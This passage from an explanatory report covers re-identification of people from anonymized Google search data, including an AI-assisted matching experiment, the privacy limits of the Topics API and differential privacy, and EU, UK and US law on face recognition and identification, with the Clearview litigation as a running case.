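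The intruders mostly started with a person, then looked for that person's searches. AI tools collected names and dates from the public programs of conferences and sports events, then added each person's employer, home town, languages and hobbies from public pages. Inside Google's locked environment, the AI model Gemini picked out distinctive terms from each profile, and the intruders pulled matching searches from the right region and week. Gemini then suggested which searches belonged to whom. Travelers were good targets. If someone at a conference abroad looks up library hours in a small town back home, in a language few people around them use, they may be the only person who could plausibly have made that search.

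The team targeted 98,501 people and submitted a name for 1,972 of them. Google confirmed 93, rejected 1,118 and could not settle 761, often because the user had not signed in. Most of the work ran without human review:

| Method | People targeted | Correctly identified | Share of targets | Share of checkable names that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed the AI's matches | 35,516 | 16 | 0.045% | 11.3% |
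| No final review | 62,985 | 77 | 0.122% | 5.2% |

The whole project took 283 hours, or about three hours and €105 of labor per correct name. That excludes the cost of running the AI and of Google's checking. Without Google's help, an outsider would have had a list with about one correct name in twenty and no easy way to tell which names were correct.

The researchers call the risk of identification insignificant, because 0.094% of targets is well below the threshold of 0.47% that they had set beforehand. They started from a 5% risk, the strictest figure in the existing standards for sensitive data. If V is the share of people whom an attack would expose, they put the risk at

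1 − (1 − 0.3V)(1 − 0.126V)

where 0.3 is the assumed chance that a recipient attacks the data on purpose and 0.126 is the chance of a data breach, a figure they borrowed from US health care.

The risk reaches 5% when V is about 12%. The limit for any one team fell to 0.47% after allowing for errors in the data, matches nobody can verify and five teams attacking at once.

The risk estimate therefore depends heavily on the assumptions. By this standard, the team could have identified about 460 of its targets and still called the risk insignificant. If every unresolved match was correct, the rate would be 0.867%, above the threshold, though d'Entremont and colleagues consider that unlikely. An average also reveals little about the risk to the people who are easiest to find, and in one Belgian district confirmed matches alone put the rate above the threshold.

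The low figure is more believable because it went against the interest of the sponsor, Google, which is arguing that the anonymization is too weak. But the intruders worked under restrictions that a criminal would ignore. Their ethics board ruled out searching for friends and relatives, and they used no social media pages that require a login. They also lacked the search logs and advertising data that a rival search engine would have. They assumed that Google's software detects names well and did not look for names it had missed. On the other hand, the rate for the general population may be lower, because more public information is available about conference speakers than about most people. Attacks that started from a search and looked for its author produced only two suspected matches, too few for Google to check.

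Another group given access to the data, at the Universitat Rovira i Virgili in Spain, reached a more worrying conclusion. It identified people by first name and surname, uncovered confidential information and linked searches that one user had made over time, according to RTVE's *¿Está garantizado el anonimato de las búsquedas en Google?*, a radio program of December 2, 2026. The program's summary gives no numbers. The two findings are compatible, because a method can expose some people and still miss 99.9% of those it targets.

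The Commission's rules also protect only the person searching, although looking up a neighbor's illness can expose the neighbor. Talus (2026), who chairs the European Data Protection Board, told the Commission in May that EU data protection law still applies in full to the personal data of people whom others search for.

### A low measured risk at Google

Google had earlier designed a system that revealed much less. The Topics interface in its Chrome browser let advertisers learn a little about visitors without following them from site to site. Each week the browser worked out a person's five main interests from a list of about 350. A website that requested a topic received one of the five at random or, 5% of the time, a random topic from the whole list. The site got the same topic all week, so it learned nothing more by repeating the request.

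Two websites could still compare notes. If a visitor to one site and a visitor to the other have similar topics week after week, they may be the same person. Carey and colleagues, most of them at Google, proved a ceiling on how often anyone could succeed at this kind of matching:

accuracy ≤ (1 ÷ n) × Σ maxᵢ P(i, o)

An attacker's chance of matching a report to the right user has an upper limit. It is the sum, over all possible reports, of the highest probability that any user produces that report, divided by the number of users. One week of Google's Topics API has 350 possible reports, each with a probability of at most 19%, so the sum is at most 67. Among 10 million users, an attacker who relies on the topics alone therefore has at most a 67 in 10 million chance of being right.

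The number of possible reports multiplies every week, and this simple version of the ceiling rises with it. It reaches about 3% after three weeks and passes 100% after four, when it no longer limits anything. For longer periods Carey and colleagues simulated attacks on 10 million users, based on real browsing histories. The best attack, a neural network trained on 20 million other people, matched fewer than 3% of users correctly after eight weekly periods. (The periods overlapped, because the researchers had only four weeks of data.)

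That is a low rate, but 3% of 10 million is 300,000 people. The simulation also left out other clues that websites have, such as a visitor's network address, and it tested only the attacks that Google's researchers thought of, so a better attack might have succeeded more often. Topics was also weak by the standard of differential privacy. In a single week, a given topic was up to 1,331 times as likely to come from someone who had it among their five interests as from someone who didn't, which makes epsilon about 7.2.

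Nobody is likely to find out, because Google announced in October 2025 that it would retire Topics, after few companies had adopted it. Google had already given up its plan to remove third-party cookies from Chrome. These small files let advertisers recognize the same browser on every site that carries their code, which reveals more than Topics did.

### Faces and letters

Differential privacy requires someone to add noise to people's data before outsiders see it. A camera in the street records faces directly, without that step. The camera's owner could add noise to the stored embeddings, but an owner who wants to identify people has no reason to.

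Forum posts have a similar problem, since the text itself is what gets released. Researchers have built programs that rewrite text with differential privacy. If the guarantee covers a whole text, any other text must be almost as likely to produce the same rewritten version. A letter about missing money and a recipe for soup would have to produce nearly the same range of results, so the rewritten version could keep little of the original meaning.

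Randomizing text one word at a time destroys most of it unless the privacy guarantee is very weak. Suppose a program keeps each word with some probability and otherwise swaps it for a random one from a vocabulary of 10,000. At an epsilon of 1.1 per word, it would keep about three words in 10,000. To keep nine words in ten, it needs an epsilon of 11.4 per word. Because the epsilons add up across words, a 200-word letter would then have a total epsilon of nearly 2,300.

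Some programs therefore relax the guarantee, so that it mainly hides which of several similar words the writer used. The resulting text is easier to read, with "funds" in place of "money" and "manager" in place of "boss". But a colleague who knows that only two people had access to the account can still work out who wrote the letter.

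## Can law limit identification where technical protection fails?

In 2016 Barclays, a British bank, received an anonymous letter criticizing a senior employee. Its chief executive, Jes Staley, had the bank's security staff try to find out who wrote it. They failed, but in 2018 British regulators fined Staley £642,430 for his part in the attempt. Rewriting the letter in another style could only have made the search harder, while a law can punish the person who searches and still applies when identification software improves.

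Some researchers who study technical protections now recommend law instead. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues showed that a face recognition operator can defeat any photo-altering tool by waiting, and advised people to post fewer public pictures or push for legislation. The usual objection is that a ban binds only those who obey it or get caught. This objection is strongest when regulators can't find or reach the people searching. They could find and reach Staley because he ran a regulated bank in London.

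### What European law forbids

The main privacy law in the EU is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain kept in slightly altered form after Brexit. It treats a photo of a face as ordinary personal data. An embedding made from the photo is biometric data if it can single someone out, and Article 9 forbids using it to identify people unless one of ten exceptions applies. One exception is explicit consent. Another covers data that people have "manifestly made public". The European Data Protection Board says this exception does not cover embeddings made from copied profile pictures, because people who post a photo have not published its embedding. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

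Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned selling or using AI that builds or expands a face recognition database by untargeted scraping of the internet or security camera footage (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*). The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* compare such scraping to a vacuum cleaner and give the example of an unnamed company that copies faces from Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and Venmo, much as Clearview AI did. According to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the ban with authority.

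On the Commission's reading, the ban has several gaps. It allows targeted scraping, which includes collecting pictures of one particular person, or taking a stranger's photo and searching the live web for matches. The ban covers only faces, so a company could gather voices from podcasts without breaching it. A gallery that existed before the ban can stay if its owner stops using AI scraping to expand it. The ban applies to building a gallery, while other rules govern searching one.

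The GDPR closes some of these gaps. The Commission considers that EU data protection law provides no legal basis for scraping faces indiscriminately, with or without AI. It also says a company can't avoid the AI Act by scraping one group after another until it has scraped everybody.

### Live cameras and stored footage

The AI Act also bars police from using live biometric identification in public places, with exceptions. Police may use it to find missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or to respond to an imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack. They may also use it to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, but not to look for shoplifters. A country must first pass a law permitting such searches, and a judge or independent authority must approve each one. In an emergency, police can start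 first and request approval within 24 hours, but they must stop and delete the results if approval is refused.

Police can still film a march and identify people in the footage later. The Act classes this as high-risk but doesn't ban it. AlgorithmWatch complains that it is unclear whether "later" means after a minute or after a day. The Act will also require police to get approval for many such searches, though not to identify a suspect for the first time. But in July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, including those used in law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules now start on December 2, 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The same amendment added a ban on sexually explicit deepfakes, so it did not weaken the Act in every respect.

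The law is therefore strictest when the police have the least time to improve their tools, although a later search is probably more dangerous for a protester.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the EU AI Act's general exceptions, such as the one for national security, also apply to its bans, so governments can sometimes use methods the Act would otherwise prohibit. In Germany, the interior ministry wants the migration office to compare asylum seekers' photos with faces on the internet. AlgorithmWatch argues that this requires a database of the kind the Act prohibits. The ministry might reply that each search targets one person, which the Commission's guidelines seem to allow if the software searches the live web without storing a database of faces.

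Britain has no statute on police face recognition. In 2020 its Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because the force's policies left officers too free to choose whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. Police forces wrote new policies and continued using the technology. The government opened a consultation on a dedicated law in December 2025.

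### Suing in Illinois

The United States has no federal law on face recognition. *Facial Recognition AI* (Hu, 2025) calls the technology largely unregulated and notes that people have challenged Clearview mostly under state privacy laws. Federal regulators can still enforce general rules against unfair business practices. In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) barred the drugstore chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years because its system had produced false matches.

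The best-known state law is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008. It requires companies to get written consent before collecting a fingerprint, a voiceprint, or a scan of someone's face, hand, retina or iris. Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue without waiting for a regulator. They can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one.

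In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that every scan counted as a separate violation. A worker who scanned a fingerprint four times a day could then claim $1 million over 250 working days. In 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery, which cuts that claim to $1,000. A federal appeals court has since applied the limit to cases that were already pending, according to the law firm Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026).

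The change hardly helps the owner of a large face gallery, because damages still grow with the number of people in it. A gallery of a million people from Illinois could cost its owner $1 billion in damages. Converting one photo of each person into an embedding would cost about $21 at the prices worked out earlier.

*In re Clearview AI* (2026), a ruling by the Seventh Circuit federal appeals court, lists settlements of $650 million by Facebook, $100 million by Google, $92 million by TikTok and $35 million by Snap. Nine months after a judge approved its settlement, Facebook shut down its face recognition system and deleted the face templates of more than a billion people. It cited public concern and unclear rules, so the lawsuit may not have been the only cause. A state can also get large payments without giving people a private right to sue. Only the attorney general can enforce the similar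 law in Texas, and he got $1.4 billion from Facebook's owner, Meta, in 2024.

### Did any of this stop Clearview?

Clearview has faced nearly all of these laws. DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025) recounts that privacy groups complained to several European regulators in May 2021, and that a number of those regulators fined the company. Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands alone imposed about €96 million in fines between 2022 and 2024. That is a little under half of the company's January 2024 valuation of about $225 million, which the Seventh Circuit cites.

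The fines have had little visible effect. Clearview has no office in the EU and called the Dutch fine unenforceable. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb said the company was ignoring European regulators and filed a criminal complaint against it and its managers, who could face arrest if they traveled to Europe. In the Czech article *60 miliard tváří*, Vlačihová describes the case as a test of Europe's ability to enforce the GDPR and says the test is not going well. Meanwhile, Clearview's gallery has kept growing.

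Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined Clearview £7,552,800 in May 2022 and ordered it to delete British residents' data. Clearview appealed, and a lower tribunal decided in 2023 that the ICO had no power over a foreign company serving foreign police. In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025). The GDPR covers a foreign company whose data processing relates to monitoring people's behavior in the country. The judges interpreted this broadly, holding that monitoring can be fully automatic and that the law can cover a company because its customers do the monitoring. The ICO welcomed the ruling in *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) as upholding its ability to protect residents wherever the company is based.

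The Upper Tribunal then sent the case back for a decision on the fine itself, and Clearview appealed again. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, describes the three-day hearing that began on October 19, 2026. Four and a half years after the fine, the two sides were still arguing about whether the ICO could impose it. Clearview denied that it monitors anyone and argued that its work for foreign governments falls outside British law. Rijo's account of these arguments comes from Privacy International, a charity that intervened against Clearview. The charity says the appeal fails if the court finds that Clearview itself monitors people.

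American law changed Clearview's conduct more. In May 2022 the company settled a case that the American Civil Liberties Union had brought under BIPA, the Illinois biometric privacy law. The settlement permanently bars Clearview from giving private parties access to its database unless they comply with BIPA, and requires it to let Illinois residents opt out. Its customers had included private companies that wanted to identify people on their security cameras. Since the settlement, the Seventh Circuit reports, Clearview has sold only to federal and state agencies and their contractors. When new privacy laws in other states required an opt-out, it either offered one there or left the state.

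A separate class action for everyone in the database produced less. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so in 2023 the lawyers agreed that the class would receive the value of a 23% stake if the company were sold or listed on the stock market. That stake was worth about $51.75 million at the January 2024 valuation. A court-appointed official could instead demand 17% of the revenue Clearview had earned since a judge approved the deal. At $1,000 each, $51.75 million would cover fewer than 52,000 people in a state of nearly 13 million.

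The deal put no new limits on Clearview's business. All eight original class representatives refused to support the deal, and the lawyers found four new ones. Public Citizen, a consumer group that represented two objectors, argued that the deal effectively required people to endorse the activity they had sued over. The victims would have received more money if Clearview had grown.

On July 13, 2026, the Seventh Circuit threw out the settlement because nobody had separately represented the people who would receive the fewest shares. Illinois residents would have received ten shares each, residents of three other states five, and everyone else one. The judges did not object in principle to paying victims with a stake in the company or to letting the scraping continue. They wrote that the objectors had identified no statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violated, and left the wider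 question to legislators.

The lawsuits therefore took away Clearview's private customers without stopping its scraping. The company still has government customers, including US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Techdirt mentions ICE's spending on Clearview in a July 2026 post about the agency's surveillance tools.

### Do the police follow the rules?

Much of what is known about police compliance comes from individual scandals. In Austria, police compared a photo taken at a protest with a database of more than 600,000 faces and opened a criminal investigation into an innocent person. The country's data protection authority ruled the search unlawful, but only after the investigation had taken place, according to *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*, a report by epicenter.works, the campaign group that filed the complaint.

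Local limits on police use of face recognition in the United States have not always worked. In 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that police in San Francisco and Austin, which had both banned their officers from using the technology, had asked neighboring forces to run searches for them. A ban in one city does little if a nearby force has the software and will run searches on request. In 2025 the *Post* reported that officers in New Orleans had for two years received live alerts from a private network of more than 200 cameras, although a city ordinance allowed only searches for specific suspects in violent crimes.

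Training rules have also come late. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2023 that federal law enforcement staff had run about 60,000 face searches before their agencies required any training in the technology.

Police also use photos that people supplied for other purposes. Big Brother Watch reported in 2025 that British police searches of the passport photo database had risen from two in 2020 to 417 in 2023.

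This evidence does not establish how often police break the rules. Cases come to light when someone obtains records, leaks them or complains, and people correctly identified by an unlawful search may never learn of it. Violations could be more common than these reports suggest, or they could be rare exceptions among many lawful searches. The AI Act requires annual reports on live identification, which might eventually help, but they will contain only what police choose or remember to record.

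### Does any law cover naming a writer?

Biometric laws are mostly written for faces and fingerprints. BIPA expressly excludes "writing samples" from its biometric identifiers, probably because the legislature was thinking of handwriting. The AI Act's definition is broader, but the Commission's guidelines, in discussing a ban on software that infers emotions at work and in schools, treat how someone types as biometric data and not the text itself. On that reasoning, the Act's biometric rules would not apply to a model that recognizes an author's prose. But the passage concerns emotions, so the question remains open.

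The GDPR might go further. Its definition of biometric data includes behavioral characteristics that technical processing can use to identify someone, and habits of writing style could fit. Even if they don't, the ordinary rules apply to any text whose author someone could identify by means "reasonably likely to be used". Courts have to weigh the cost and time involved and the technology available when deciding what is likely, so more text can become personal data as identification gets cheaper. A post that only an expensive investigator could have traced in 2015 may now qualify because an AI agent can trace it for a few dollars.

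In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data, under which the same data could be personal for one company but not for another. As of July 2026, the proposal had not yet completed the EU's legislative process, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

Enforcing these rules against someone who asks a chatbot for a name would be difficult. The GDPR exempts purely personal activity, so someone who privately searches for the person behind an account may break no rule until they publish the answer. An employer has no such exemption and would need a legal basis for the search. The company that made the model is easier to find, but the model holds no entry on a particular person that a regulator could order the company to erase. AI companies' own refusals to identify people are rare and voluntary.

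In Britain, it has been a crime since 2018 to identify people from data that an organization has stripped of identifying details, unless the organization consents. This would cover an outsider who matched a hospital's nameless records to patients. It probably wouldn't cover someone who unmasked a forum user, because the user chose the pseudonym and no organization had removed identifying details.

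### Laws that help the searcher

Governments can exempt themselves from limits on identification. Illinois's biometric privacy law, BIPA, doesn't apply to state and local agencies or to contractors working for them, which is partly why Clearview could keep those agencies as customers. Governments can also ban the simplest defenses against identification. France has banned covering the face in public since 2011, with exceptions for health, work and some events, so a protester who wears a mask to avoid being identified by cameras may be committing an offense.

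The state often doesn't need recognition software, because it can order a company to hand over a name. In 2017 US Customs and Border Protection demanded that Twitter reveal who ran an account critical of the government's immigration policy. Twitter sued, and the agency withdrew its demand the next day. Few account holders have a large company willing to go to court for them. Private plaintiffs can ask a judge to unmask someone who they say has defamed them. Many American courts first require the plaintiff to notify the anonymous writer and produce evidence for the claim. These requirements protect critics from people who sue only to get a name, but someone who uses an AI agent to find the name without a court order doesn't have to meet them.

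Laws that require age checks create new records of who people are, including adults, because a site has to learn something about its adult visitors to keep children out. Since July 2025, sites that show pornography in Britain have had to check visitors' ages, for example with an identity document, a credit card or software that estimates age from a face. The US Supreme Court upheld a similar Texas law in June 2025, and Australia has barred children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms since December 2025.

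Such records can leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained images of identity documents from about 70,000 users, who had submitted them to appeal decisions about their age. In 2007 South Korea went further and required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted comments. In 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of two popular services, and the Constitutional Court struck the law down a year later. Sites can check age without keeping a name, for instance by deleting a selfie after using it to estimate age, but users have to trust the site to delete it.

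### Who pays when identification is illegal

A law deters someone to the extent that

expected penalty = chance of a penalty × size of the penalty

exceeds what the name is worth to them. Both factors are larger for big organizations. Breaching one of the AI Act's bans can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, that is €70 million, so even a 5% chance of the full fine has an expected cost of €3.5 million. Now suppose a man photographs a stranger on a train and finds her name with a $30 face search. If he has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a €5,000 fine, his expected cost is five cents.

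The law can make mass identification unprofitable for a company with offices, customers and a bank account in the country concerned. It does much less against one person using a public tool, unless it stops the tool from being sold. A determined government can exempt itself from the law. Clearview falls somewhere between the company and the lone searcher, because European regulators can easily identify it but have trouble enforcing the law against it.

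Regulators can also order a company to delete photos it has already copied, which no cloaking tool can do. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete the pictures of people who had closed their accounts, along with the face recognition models it had developed using customers' photos. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports that Clearview has argued in the British case that an order to delete data could end its business. This suggests that Clearview does not think it could safely ignore such an order.

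Deleting footage is permanent only if nobody else has a copy. If a later government lifts a ban on searching footage, the police can search whatever they kept while the ban was in force.
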